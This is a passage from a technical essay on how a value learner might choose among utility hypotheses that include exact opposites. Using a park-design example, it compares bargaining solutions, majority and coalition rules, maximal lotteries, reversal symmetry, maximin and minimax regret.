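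Opposite hypotheses can sometimes both gain if we score each one in the case where it is true, but Demski's baseline already includes those gains. In the example where T and −T are equally likely and answers are right 90% of the time, the updating policy follows the answer and scores 0.8 under each hypothesis. Any other policy lowers at least one of these scores. So the pair still makes the product zero, and the rule is still indifferent to an improvement in noise that the updating policy does not make.

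### Two possible repairs

The first repair treats exact opposites as the limit of near-opposites. Replace −T with N = −x + εy, where ε is a small positive number. This describes visitors who want lawn and also care slightly about quiet. No hypothesis loses if 0 ≤ x ≤ εy, and the product of the gains is

x(εy − x)y.

For a given y, the first two factors add up to εy, so their product is largest when they are equal, at x = εy/2. The whole product is then ε²y³/4, which increases with y, so the solution is x = ε/2 and y = 1. With ε = 0.1, the design is (0.05, 1) and the gains are 0.05, 0.05 and 1. As ε shrinks, the solution approaches (0, 1), which is the obvious answer for the exact pair, even though the rule does not select a design at ε = 0.

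In theory, the best design in this example is still unique and sensible when the hypotheses are only approximate negatives, although Demski says that these cause the same trouble as exact ones. But the product is tiny (0.00000025 when ε = 0.001), so a system that searches imprecisely might miss the difference between the best design and the present park.

However, the limit depends on how N approaches −T, and the designer cannot tell from the exact pair which approach to use. Visitors who want lawn might instead slightly like music, so that N = −x − εy. Avoiding a loss under every hypothesis then requires x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x ≤ −εy, which only (0, 0) satisfies. The solution is therefore the present park for every positive ε, and so is the limit.

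The second repair leaves out of the product any hypothesis that can't gain. Economists use a similar convention with maximum Nash welfare, a method of dividing indivisible goods by maximising the product of people's utilities. If there are two goods and three people, someone gets nothing, so the product is always zero. Economists then find the largest group whose members can all get something at once, and maximise the product over that group. In the set {T, −T, Q}, only Q can gain without another hypothesis losing, so the system maximises y and chooses (0, 1).

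This repair works better than the limit because it doesn't depend on a direction of approach. It also leaves no doubt about which hypotheses to include. If one policy benefits U₁ and harms no hypothesis, and another does the same for U₂, a coin toss between them benefits both. So all the hypotheses that can gain without harming another can gain together. But the system must still protect the hypotheses it leaves out of the product. Otherwise it could set x to anything, since Q doesn't depend on the trees.

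Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution handles a single exact pair without repair, provided the system calculates each maximum gain only over policies that score at least as well as the baseline under every hypothesis. Those maxima are 0 for T, 0 for −T and 1 for Q, and the design (0, 1) achieves all of them. If the system calculated them over all policies, each maximum would be 1, and equal shares of the maximum gains would require x = −x = y, which is possible only at (0, 0). For the near-opposite N = −x + εy, equal shares are impossible except at the baseline, but the system can instead maximize the smallest share, which gives x = ε/2 and y = 1, the same as the Nash solution.

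### Nothing to bargain over

Neither repair works when the set contains the exact opposite of every hypothesis and both hypotheses in each pair cover the same outcomes. No Pareto improvement on the baseline then exists, so the system can only return the baseline or an outcome that every hypothesis rates as equally good. This applies to any rule that rejects outcomes that some hypothesis rates below the baseline, including Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

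With T, −T, Q and −Q, no hypothesis can gain without its opposite losing, so the second repair leaves nothing in the product. The first doesn't help either. Suppose we replace −T with −x + εy and −Q with −y + δx, for small positive ε and δ. Avoiding losses now requires 0 ≤ x ≤ εy and 0 ≤ y ≤ δx, so y ≤ εδy, and x and y must both be zero. The solution is the present park both before and after we take the limit. The result is the same if ε or δ is negative.

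An open-minded system could therefore abandon a good plan as soon as it thinks of one more possibility. Suppose it begins with T, −T and Q, uses the second repair and decides to make the park quiet. It then considers that visitors might want music. Even if it gives −Q a weight of one in a million, a quiet park is worse than the present one under −Q, so bargaining from the present park leaves it unchanged. Anyone who wanted to keep the park noisy could do so just by mentioning music, much as Alice's opponent can make her think of crazy drivers just by driving on.

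### The choice of baseline

If the set is closed under negation, choosing the baseline amounts to choosing the policy. A commenter on Demski's essay about comparing utilities listed several candidates for the baseline. One is what each party could guarantee itself by acting alone, but a hypothesis cannot act. Another is an equal division of resources. If each of the park's four hypotheses controlled a quarter of the ground, and utilities averaged over the area, the trees would cancel the lawn and the quiet would cancel the music, so the result would again be as good as the present park. For voting and for AI that serves several people, the commenter suggested maximising the utility of a randomly chosen participant.

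For hypotheses, this means drawing one at random according to the learner's weights and doing what is best under it, as in Thompson sampling. If the system leaves alone the feature that doesn't matter under the chosen hypothesis, the average level of trees is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.3 and the average level of quiet is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2. If the system instead sets that feature by a second draw between the two hypotheses under which the feature does matter, both averages double.

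| Baseline | What bargaining returns, on average | Expected utility by the learner's weights |
|---|---|---|
| The present park | (0, 0) | 0 |
| One random hypothesis decides | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.13 |
| A second draw settles the other feature | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.26 |
| Maximise expected utility | (1, 1) | 0.50 |
| Bare lawn with loudspeakers | (−1, −1) | −0.50 |

Every row uses the same bargaining rule. Evidence doesn't affect the result if the baseline is the present park, but if the baseline is a random draw, the average design shifts with the weights.

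Using maximum expected utility as the baseline requires a common scale, which bargaining was supposed to avoid, although this baseline looks best in the table. The strongest reason to prefer a random draw is that it needs only the weights, so rescaling a hypothesis does not affect it. Writing −Q as −10y changed the best design under the weighted sum from quiet to music, but it does not change the draw, because −Q still ranks music highest. The draw's main disadvantage is that a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of determining the whole design. That hardly matters for a lawn, but if that hypothesis is the exact opposite of human welfare, the draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the worst possible outcome.

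Bargaining between people can usually improve on a random draw, because most people prefer a guaranteed compromise to a gamble between extremes. Bargaining between hypotheses can't improve on a random draw if the set is closed under negation, because any compromise with higher expected utility than the gamble under one hypothesis has lower expected utility under the opposite hypothesis.

When each hypothesis is scored in its own case and none is nosy, the present park becomes a much better baseline. In the example with only T and −T, following the visitors' answer then gains 0.8 under each hypothesis, and the product of the gains, 0.64, is the largest possible. The weights can also affect the choice. If T has probability 0.95 and the system uses the probabilities as exponents, it sets x = 1 when the answer is trees, but only about −0.56 when the answer is lawn. This scores 0.84 under T and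 0.40 under −T. Maximising expected utility would mean ignoring the answer and planting trees, which scores −1 under −T.

The baseline also matters when some hypotheses can gain. With only T and Q and the limit x + y ≤ 1, the Nash solution from the present park is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the designer instead starts from a park with loud music, at (0, −1). The gain under Q then includes turning off the music, and the Nash solution moves to (1, 0), which spends the whole budget on trees. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution moves less, to (2/3, 1/3).

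When people bargain, this sensitivity rewards threats. Demski imagines two people splitting a dollar, one of whom can destroy $20 belonging to the other at no cost. If the baseline includes that destruction, the Nash solution gives the whole dollar to the person making the threat, because even with none of the dollar the victim is $20 better off than at the baseline. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution leaves the victim less than five cents. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses a solution in which each player names a fallback strategy, and the baseline is the result of playing the two strategies against each other. Diffractor suggests using kinder fallback points to make threats less effective, but treats the problem as open. Hypotheses can't make threats, but the designer can produce the same distortion by choosing a baseline that is much worse under one hypothesis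 than under another.

One researcher has suggested having people bargain twice to set a better baseline for an AI that serves many of them. The first round replaces each person's utility function with one that assumes everyone else's experiences are already as that person would like them. If Bill wants trees in his own garden and bare ground in Ann's, he bargains only about his own, because his modified utility function takes Ann's bare ground for granted. The second round uses the original utility functions, and its baseline is the utility each person actually gets from the first agreement. A similar method might work for nosy hypotheses, with the other case in place of Ann's garden. The first round would lead the system to do what people want in each case, and the second would permit trades. But the method can't reconcile T with −T when both are about the same trees and no evidence distinguishes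 them.

In that proposal, the first round starts from a baseline in which everybody dies, so that nobody ends up with an outcome they consider worse than death. This works only if everyone can gain from that baseline. Someone who sincerely believes it would be best if no people existed would lose from any other outcome, so under a rule that allows no losers, that one person could block every outcome except extinction. The researcher accepts that the system may have to filter out such people, and another participant in the discussion objected that there is more than one way to draw the line. The park example raises the same question about where to draw the line between hypotheses. Removing −Q would be enough for bargaining to result in a quiet park, but to get trees as well, the designer would also have to remove −T.

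## Coalitions and majorities of hypotheses

Bargaining permits no change in the park case because any hypothesis, however improbable, can block one. One remedy is to allow a change if the hypotheses under which it lowers utility have a small enough total probability. Such a rule uses the learner's probabilities, as a weighted sum does. But it considers only whether utility rises or falls under each hypothesis, not by how much, so it doesn't need to put the hypotheses' utilities on a common scale.

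### Enough weight in favour, or little enough against

For a change from π to π′, let G be the total weight of the hypotheses that gain and L the total weight of those that lose. The designer can set a minimum for G or a maximum for L. A Pareto improvement has G > 0 and L = 0, which is the strictest limit on losses. Simple majority, at the other end, requires only that G > L.

If no hypothesis is indifferent, G and L add up to 1, so requiring G ≥ 0.85 is the same as requiring L ≤ 0.15. The two requirements differ in the park, where moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) makes no difference under Q or −Q, so G is 0.40 and L is 0.10. A rule that requires G > 0.5 would rule out this change, although G is four times L. This is a problem for large hypothesis sets, where many changes matter only under a few hypotheses.

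When the set is closed under negation, simple majority has a close connection to the weighted sum. If Δx and Δy are the changes in x and y, then in the park

G − L = 0.3·sign(Δx) + 0.2·sign(Δy),

where the sign is 1 for an increase, −1 for a decrease and 0 for no change. The numbers 0.3 and 0.2 are the differences in weight within each pair, as in the weighted sum, which changes by 0.3Δx + 0.2Δy. Simple majority therefore uses the same coefficients but ignores the size of each change. Writing −Q as −10y has no effect on it.

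### Leaving out the spoiler

At the end of *Geometric UDT*, Demski suggests that a policy might only have to be Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition", chosen so that it includes human values with very high probability. He left out Slider's consensus spoiler because agents who form a coalition by bargaining gain nothing by including someone who opposes whatever they want. He mentioned the version of Harsanyi's theorem with negative weights, which would let the coalition count the spoiler's losses as gains, but thought a weight of zero was probably enough.

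Giving hypotheses outside the coalition a weight of zero also seems safer than giving them a negative weight. Suppose the set is {T, −T, Q}, where T = x is spending on trees and Q = y is spending on quiet, with x + y ≤ 1. If the coalition {T, Q} gives each member a weight of 1 and −T gets zero, the total is x + y, so trees and quiet are equally good uses of the money. If −T gets −1 instead, the total is 2x + y, and the system spends everything on trees only because a hypothesis opposes them.

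Demski's reason for exclusion works equally well in both directions. T gains nothing by including −T, but −T gains nothing by including T either. This explains why a coalition shouldn't contain both, but not which one it should leave out. Starting from the present park, each coalition in the left half of this table has a mirror image that wants the reverse:

| Coalition | Weight | Best design | Mirror image | Weight | Best design |
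|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {T, Q} | 0.75 | (1, 1) | {−T, −Q} | 0.25 | (−1, −1) |
| {T, −Q} | 0.55 | (1, −1) | {−T, Q} | 0.45 | (−1, 1) |

A coalition can outweigh its mirror image only if some opposite hypotheses have unequal weights. If the two hypotheses in every pair had equal weight, G would equal L for every change, and no change would have a majority. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) shows that something close to this symmetry is necessary for stability. Each voter has a direction in which they would most like to move from a given policy. The policy cannot be defeated by any majority if and only if every cone of directions contains the same share of voters as the opposite cone. A set of equally weighted opposites satisfies this condition at every interior design.

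With the park's actual weights, both {T, Q} and {T, −Q} have more than half the total, and they agree on trees but not on noise. If a change is allowed only when hypotheses with more than half the total weight gain from it, the system can settle on x = 1, but no change in noise can then meet this requirement, because Q has only 0.35. Every design with x = 1 is therefore acceptable. The rule G > L does better here because 0.35 exceeds 0.15, so it selects (1, 1).

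To determine the whole design, Demski's winning coalition must leave out one hypothesis from each pair of opposites, so its probability is at most the sum of the larger probabilities from each pair, which is 0.75 in the park example. The coalition {T, Q, −Q} includes the true hypothesis with probability 0.90, but Pareto-optimality for this coalition requires only x = 1 and does not determine the noise. After 20 answers that together favour trees by 17 million to one, leaving out −T barely lowers the coalition's probability. But when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as (p, R) and (−p, −R) do, no amount of evidence makes it safe to leave one out.

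Limiting the total weight outside the coalition is at least better than dropping every hypothesis below some cutoff. A cutoff of 0.001 would remove a thousand hypotheses with a weight of 0.0005 each, even though together they have half the total weight. The coalition must also avoid larger groups of hypotheses that cancel, such as x, y and −x−y, or it will have no Pareto improvements even if it contains no exact opposites.

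### The same change in one step or two

Suppose the designer allows a change if the hypotheses under which it is worse have a total weight of at most 0.15. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is worse only under −T, which has a weight of 0.10, so the designer allows it. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is worse only under −Q, which has a weight of 0.15, so the designer allows that too. But moving directly from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is worse under both hypotheses, which have a total weight of 0.25, so the designer doesn't allow it.

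The designer could avoid this inconsistency by always comparing designs with the present park rather than with the last design the system accepted. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) then pass, but (1, 1) does not. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) also fails, because it averages (0.5, 0.5), which is worse than the present park under both −T and −Q. The rule therefore allows either trees or quiet but provides no way to choose between them.

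Accepting any sequence of permitted steps is more dangerous. Suppose seven hypotheses have equal weight, about 0.143 each. One step raises the policy's score by 0.1 under six of them and lowers it by 1 under the seventh. Six more steps do the same, each lowering the score under a different hypothesis. Every step is permitted, but under each hypothesis the gains total 0.6 and the loss is 1, so the final policy is worse than the original under all seven. Giving each hypothesis an exact opposite with a weight of 0.001 wouldn't prevent this, because each step would still harm less than 0.15 of the weight.

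The same thing can happen to voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) considers rules under which q out of n voters must agree, with q less than n. Whoever controls the agenda can leave every voter with nothing if there are at least n/(n − q) rounds of voting. If 85 of 100 voters must agree, seven rounds are enough. A system that evaluates whole policies once, against a fixed baseline, avoids this danger, but (1, 1) fails under it.

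### A cycle

Simple majority can also make the system cycle through options without settling on one. Suppose the city must use one corner of the park for a pond (A), a playground (B) or a café (C), and the learner has six hypotheses about how visitors rank them.

| Ranking, best first | Weight | Exact opposite | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 | C, B, A | 1/30 |
| B, C, A | 0.30 | A, C, B | 1/30 |
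| C, A, B | 0.30 | B, A, C | 1/30 |

The pond ranks above the playground in A-B-C, C-A-B and A-C-B, so it wins with 0.30 + 0.30 + 1/30 ≈ 0.633 of the weight. Likewise, the playground beats the café and the café beats the pond, each with 0.633. A system that accepted every change favored by a majority of the weight would replace the pond with a café, the café with a playground and the playground with a pond, and then repeat the cycle.

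If every hypothesis gives the options utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, each option has an expected utility of 0.5. A system that maximised the weighted sum would therefore leave the pond alone if rebuilding it cost anything.

Simple majority can't produce a cycle in the main design of the park. Because 0.3 is greater than 0.2, the design with more trees always wins, and noise matters only when the number of trees is equal. With three pairs, there may be no single pair that decides the result in this way, and cycles become possible.

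### The core and larger majorities

The core is the set of options that no majority would replace. In *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026), for example, a feasible policy is in the core if no other feasible policy is strictly better for more than half of the voters. The core for the corner of the park is empty because each of the three options loses to another.

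Empty cores are normal when policies differ in more than one respect. *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals* (Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey, 2019) reviews results for voters who each want the policy as close as possible to an ideal point. With two or more dimensions and an odd number of voters, the core under majority rule is empty for almost every arrangement of those points. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when the core is empty in this setting, some series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

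Martin and colleagues also describe voting with unequal weights, which is what a learner needs. A coalition wins if its weight reaches a quota. The convex hull of a coalition's ideal points is the smallest convex region that contains them, and the core consists of the points that lie in every winning coalition's hull. Suppose three equally likely hypotheses have their ideal points at the corners of a triangle. If any two of them can win, the core is empty, because the pairs' hulls are the triangle's three sides, which have no point in common. If all three must agree, the core is the whole triangle.

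Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how large a majority a rule must require to guarantee an unbeaten option. He assumed that n people choose from a convex, closed and bounded set with m dimensions, and that their preferences are continuous and convex, meaning that if two options are better than a third, so is any mixture of them. An option that no majority of d people would reject for another is guaranteed to exist if and only if d is greater than n × m/(m + 1). For a finite list of K options, the condition is that d is greater than n × (K − 1)/K, and people may have any preference orderings.

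For a park with two features, the threshold is two thirds. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) explains why it can't be lower. Suppose three equally weighted ideal points form a triangle, with the current design anywhere inside it. Moving the design straight towards one side brings it closer to both corners on that side, so two thirds of the weight favours the move. The threshold is 10/11 with ten features and approaches unanimity as more are added.

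Sets closed under negation don't always meet Greenberg's assumption that preferences are convex. If U is highest at an ideal point and falls with distance, −U is lowest there and rises with distance. Two designs on opposite sides of that point may both be good under −U while the one halfway between them is the worst possible. Preferences are convex under both a linear utility and its negation, and expected utility is linear in the probabilities of outcomes, so Greenberg's theorem applies to lotteries even when the hypotheses include exact opposites. But the set of lotteries over K outcomes has K − 1 dimensions, so a system with a million possible outcomes may need a majority of more than 99.9999% to guarantee an unbeaten lottery.

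Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, obtain a much lower threshold by assuming that people's attitudes are sufficiently similar. They restrict both individual preferences and the distribution of those preferences over the population. A 64% majority rule has no cycles under these restrictions, although any rule short of unanimity can have them otherwise. Crès and Ünver describe the condition on the distribution as σ-concavity on a compact and convex region, which roughly means that people's ideal points don't gather in separate clusters. No 64% majority can then defeat the average ideal point, however many dimensions there are.

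If the ideal points are spread evenly over a triangle, the largest majority that would move the design away from the centre is 5/9, compared with 2/3 when all the weight is at the corners. This is because a line through the centre parallel to one side cuts off a smaller triangle with 2/3 of the original's height and (2/3)² = 4/9 of its area, leaving 5/9 on the other side. In m dimensions the largest majority is 1 − (m/(m + 1))^m, which never exceeds 0.633.

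A learner that can't decide between U and −U has a distribution with one cluster around each, which is the kind these results exclude. A 64% rule happens to stop the cycle in the corner of the park, because each majority there is 63.3%. If the three opposites had no weight, each majority would rise to two thirds and the cycle would return.

Tvede and Crès point out in *Voting in Assemblies of Shareholders and Incomplete Markets* that requiring a large majority also has a drawback, because it protects the status quo. Under a 64% rule, whatever already occupies the corner of the park stays there, so the designer must again choose a baseline. Their results suggest that agreement can reduce this problem. Shareholders who trade in financial markets come to agree on the value of the assets they trade, so they can disagree only about what remains. With S possible future states and J firms, the majority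 needed for a stable outcome falls to (S − J)/(S − J + 1), which is one half if only one dimension of disagreement is left.

Evidence might have a similar effect on a learner by settling one feature after another. But noisy evidence never eliminates −U, so the number of dimensions in Greenberg's guarantee stays the same even as the disagreement becomes negligible. In practice the weights matter more than that guarantee, because a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million can hardly help to form a majority.

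Martin and colleagues propose another way to obtain a stable choice without raising the quota. Their planner knows each ideal point only to within a distance r, and makes a change only if everyone in some winning coalition would gain wherever their ideal points lie within that margin. Suppose three equally likely hypotheses have ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any two form a winning coalition. With r = 0 the core is empty, but once r reaches about 0.29, the design (0.29, 0.29) is stable. A learner could apply a similar rule by grouping similar hypotheses and counting a change as a gain for a group only if it is a gain under every hypothesis in the group. As with a higher quota, this produces stability by rejecting more changes.

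### Maximal lotteries

Another way out of a cycle is to randomise, using a maximal lottery over the options. If one option is drawn from a maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, the hypotheses that prefer the first option have, on average, at least as much weight as those that prefer the second. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, because this comparison defines a symmetric zero-sum game. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later studied them in detail. Researchers have also proposed using them to train language models on conflicting human preferences.

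If one option beats every other, as (1, 1) does in the park, the maximal lottery chooses it for certain. In the corner of the park, it gives the pond, the playground and the café a probability of one third each. If the three majorities there were unequal, each option's probability would be proportional to the margin between the other two. For example, if the pond beat the playground by 0.1, the playground beat the café by 0.2 and the café beat the pond by 0.3, the probabilities would be 2/6 for the pond, 3/6 for the playground and 1/6 for the café.

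However, a different lottery may have higher expected utility under hypotheses that hold a majority of the weight. If the first, second and third options in each ranking have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the equal lottery is worth 0.5 under every hypothesis. A lottery with probabilities of 0.35 for the pond, 0.40 for the playground and 0.25 for the café is worth 0.55 under A-B-C, 0.525 under B-C-A and 0.575 under B-A-C, which together have 0.633 of the weight. The equal lottery is therefore stable only if the system compares random draws. If it compares expected utilities under each hypothesis instead, the cycle continues among the lotteries.

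A system could also draw up a shortlist and let the visitors choose from it. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) explains a proof by Song, Nguyen and Lin that a list of five can always be chosen so that no majority prefers some other option to everything on it. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) had used the minimax theorem to prove the same for six. In the corner of the park, two are enough, because the café is better than both the pond and the playground only under hypotheses with a third of the weight. This approach works best when visitors know what they want and can say so, but then the system can also learn from them directly.

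### Coalitions that play against the rest

So far, a coalition's influence has depended only on its weight. Cooperative game theory also considers what each coalition could achieve by itself. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time, and each receives the amount by which it increases the coalition's value. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it receives over all possible orders of joining.

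The CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", determines each party's payoff by applying the Shapley formula to the results of hypothetical contests. Each coalition plays against everybody else, with each side trying to maximise its own total utility minus the other side's, and the coalition's value is what it gets in this contest. As in Nash bargaining, a party gains from being able to harm others, even though no coalition actually has to fight. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor gives the example of a player who acquires an option that costs her nothing and that her opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. She can then demand $500 for not using it.

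Hypotheses cannot act, so the designer must invent powers for them before calculating any of this. For the park, the designer could assume that any coalition with more than half the weight controls the whole design. If T joins first, the other three hypotheses control the design because they have 0.60 of the weight. Their combined utility is −x, so they choose x = −1, and T contributes −1. If T joins after Q, the coalition's value rises from −1 to 2 because T and Q can impose (1, 1), so T contributes 3. T's average contribution over all 24 orders is 2/3, which corresponds to x = 2/3.

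Alternatively, each coalition could control a share of the ground equal to its weight. Or no coalition short of all four hypotheses could change anything. These assumptions lead to different parks:

| Assumed power | Resulting design |
|---|---|
| A majority of the weight controls the whole park | (0.67, 0) |
| A coalition controls ground in proportion to its weight | (0.40, 0.27) |
| Only all four hypotheses together can change anything | (0, 0) |

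The first row has no quiet, although the learner gives Q more than twice the weight of −Q. T forms a majority with either Q or −Q, so the two are equally useful in a coalition and have the same value. The evidence about visitors does not favour one row over another.

These calculations also require utilities on a common scale, since they add up the scores of a coalition's members. CoCo values for people usually assume that the parties can pay each other, so that everyone can receive exactly the calculated amount. Hypotheses can't make payments, but this causes no difficulty in this example, because the payoffs of each opposed pair add up to zero and some design provides all the calculated payoffs.

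Diffractor suggests correlated equilibria as kinder fallback points. In these, the players may coordinate through a shared random signal, and each does what is best for itself given what the others do, so nobody chooses a fallback just to hurt an opponent. But there may be many such equilibria, and with more than two players, a coalition's value also depends on whether the outsiders cooperate with one another. The suggestion makes no difference for exact opposites, because whatever is best under T also harms −T most.

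### Small gains for the majority

The main objection to majority rule is that most people may gain very little from a decision that makes the rest lose everything. In the park, a move from (0, 1) to (0.01, −1) adds very few trees and replaces complete quiet with loud music. Utility rises under T and −Q, which together have 0.55 of the weight, so the change passes by simple majority. But expected utility under the learner's weights falls from 0.20 to −0.197, because the gain under −Q is only as large as the loss under Q, and −Q is less than half as likely as Q.

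This is a problem of fairness among people, but among hypotheses it is a bad gamble, because the visitors bear the whole loss if Q is true.

One reason for elections to ignore how strongly people feel is that voters could exaggerate to gain influence. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) examines choices between two options, considering only rules that treat voters alike and give them no incentive to misreport. In many situations, majority rule gives voters the highest expected utility of any such rule before they know which option they will prefer. In some cases where their preferences are correlated, another rule is better for everyone. Exaggeration isn't a concern for a learner, because its utility hypotheses are already written down. The remaining reason to ignore the size of gains and losses is the lack of a common scale, and even a rough scale would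 be enough to reject the loud park with its trace of trees.

The objection is less serious if utilities are bounded and a change may lower utility only under hypotheses with a small total weight. Suppose all utilities lie between −1 and 1, so that a change can lower utility by at most 2 under any hypothesis. If the limit on the total weight is 0.01, a single change can lower expected utility by at most 0.02, compared with almost 1 under simple majority. But in the park, any limit below 0.10 rules out every change from the present design. And if utilities are unbounded, no positive limit is safe. A change that raises utility by 0.01 under almost every hypothesis but lowers it by 1,000 under one with a weight of 0.001 would pass a limit of 0.01, although it lowers expected utility by about 1.

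## Cautious rules and balanced weights

Weighted sums and majorities decide between a hypothesis and its opposite by comparing their weights. If the evidence can't separate the two, as with the planner-reward pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R), the learner may have to give them equal weight. By symmetry, many rules then can't rank any option above another. Cautious rules, which judge a policy by how badly it could turn out, are an exception, but they usually favor doing nothing.

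### The symmetry argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The rule ranks the options using nothing but the hypotheses' utilities and weights.
2. If every U changes to −U and keeps its weight, the ranking reverses.
3. Each hypothesis has the same weight as its opposite.

Changing every U to −U only swaps the two members of each pair, so the hypotheses and their weights stay the same (third premise). The ranking must therefore stay the same (first premise), but it must also reverse (second premise). If the rule ranked A above B, it would also have to rank B above A, so it must be indifferent between all options. A rule that allows unranked options might leave them unranked instead, but it still couldn't prefer one option to another.

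Weighted sums and majority voting are examples. When opposites have equal weight, the sum is zero for every design and no change has a majority. Both rules satisfy the second premise, because negating the hypotheses changes the sign of the sum and swaps the weight in favor of a change with the weight against it.

A designer can avoid the conclusion by rejecting a premise. Bargaining violates the first premise because it also uses a baseline. If a rule depends on scale, writing −Q as −10y violates the third, because the set no longer contains an opposite of y of the same size. But this changes only the units, which have nothing to do with what the visitors want.

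### Reversal in voting theory

Voting theorists call the second premise reversal symmetry. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) explains it as the requirement that reversing every voter's ranking should reverse the result. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence*, quote a story from Donald Saari and a co-author that makes this plausible. After an important election in a university department, the chair turns out to have read every ballot upside down. He recounts them the right way up and announces that the same person has won. *Split Cycle* (2020) presents the condition as an extension of neutrality, the requirement that swapping two candidates on every ballot should swap their places in the result.

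A related condition, Neutral Reversal, requires that adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings change nothing. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, motivate it by supposing that each ballot contributes separately to how well each candidate does, so that opposite ballots cancel. The Pareto criterion violates Neutral Reversal because, as *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) points out, if every voter ranks A above B, adding an opposed pair ends the unanimity. Exactly opposite hypotheses about human utility prevent unanimity in the same way.

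Ding and colleagues don't claim that the argument for cancelling is decisive. One could instead hold that two opposed rankings favour the options in the middle over the polarising ones at either end. Suppose T ranks trees first, the present park second and lawn third, and −T reverses that order. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so all three get two points. Plurality voting counts only first places, so trees and lawn tie for the win. Anti-plurality voting picks the option with the fewest last places, which is the present park.

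Bubboloni and Gori show that under the Borda count, an option can win both before and after every ranking is reversed only if all the options tie. Reversing a balanced set of rankings leaves it unchanged, so all the options must tie under the Borda count. By contrast, with enough voters, plurality and anti-plurality can each choose the same single winner before and after the ballots are reversed.

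Even a rule that doesn't reverse its result when the rankings are reversed may not break the deadlock. The Minimax voting rule picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Bubboloni and Gori give an election with six voters and four options in which it picks the same winner before and after every ranking is reversed. But when the rankings are balanced, every head-to-head contest is a tie, so Minimax also treats all the options as equal. The economist Peyton Young made this result an axiom for the Borda count, and *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) states the axiom as complete indifference whenever all the head-to-head margins are zero. To choose between options in this case, a rule has to use more than those margins.

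### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin, which researchers have also applied to training on conflicting human feedback, scores a policy by its lowest utility under any hypothesis. In the park, the score is

min(x, −x, y, −y) = −max(|x|, |y|),

which is highest at (0, 0). The same thing happens with any hypothesis set closed under negation. For every U, either U(π) or −U(π) is at most zero, so no policy can score above zero, and a policy scores exactly zero only if it is worth zero under every hypothesis.

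The symmetry argument doesn't apply to maximin, because replacing each hypothesis with its opposite doesn't reverse maximin's ranking of policies. With only T and Q in the set, maximin ranks the present park above (1, −1), where the lowest score is −1. With only −T and −Q, the lowest score at (1, −1) is still −1, so the ranking is the same. The rule with the opposite attitude to risk, which scores each policy by its highest utility, doesn't reverse its ranking either. It selects the edge of the square, where at least one hypothesis is fully satisfied. Both rules break the tie by assuming an attitude to risk, without using any evidence about trees or noise.

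Minimax regret instead minimizes the largest regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) across all hypotheses. In the park, the largest regret is 1 + max(|x|, |y|), which is smallest at (0, 0), so both rules give the same answer.

Both rules amount to inaction only because the utilities are zero for the park as it stands. If the park already had some trees, at (0.5, 0), and the utilities stayed the same, both rules would have the system remove trees until x reached zero. Every hypothesis also gives an expected utility of zero to a coin toss between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so both rules rank the toss equal to the present park, though few people would call the toss cautious.

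Maximin depends on where the designer sets zero for each hypothesis. Adding 2 to the utilities of −T and −Q doesn't change the preferences they describe, but the lowest score then always comes from T or Q, so maximin chooses (1, 1). If the designer subtracts 2 instead, the lowest score always comes from −T or −Q, and the system builds the bare lawn with loudspeakers, even if those two hypotheses have a combined weight of one in a million.

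Minimax regret avoids this problem, because the added constant raises the best achievable score by the same amount, but it depends on scale. If the designer writes −Q as −10y, the regrets for noise are 1 − y and 10(1 + y), and the larger of the two is smallest at y ≈ −0.82, which means almost full music. Minimax regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose, for trees alone, that poor soil limits x to 0.5. The regret under T is then only 0.5 − x, and the rule's choice moves from x = 0 to x = −0.25. The chosen design now removes trees, even though the soil ruled out only designs the rule hadn't chosen.

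Neither rule uses the weights. Even after 20 answers that favour trees by 17 million to one, planting no trees is still optimal under both rules, because −T remains in the set. Under the Pareto criterion, an improbable hypothesis can also prevent one design from being ranked above another, but every design at least remains permissible. Maximin requires x to stay at zero.

A better reason for caution is that the learner's weights may be unreliable. The designer could apply maximin to a range of weights instead. Considering trees alone, suppose the probability of T lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Planting trees everywhere has an expected utility of at least 0.2, so the system plants them. If the range is 0.4 to 0.9, the lowest expected utility is −0.2, and the system leaves the park alone. This seems much more sensible than applying maximin to the hypotheses themselves, because the system holds back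 only when the range doesn't settle which of the two opposites is more likely.

Maximin also looks better when visitors' answers carry information and the system scores each hypothesis using the answers visitors would give if it were true. If the answers are right 90% of the time, following them scores 0.8 under both T and −T, while leaving the park alone scores zero under both. No policy has a higher minimum, so maximin follows the answers. It tends to do nothing only when policies' scores under the two hypotheses are opposites.

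### Averaging over the worst cases

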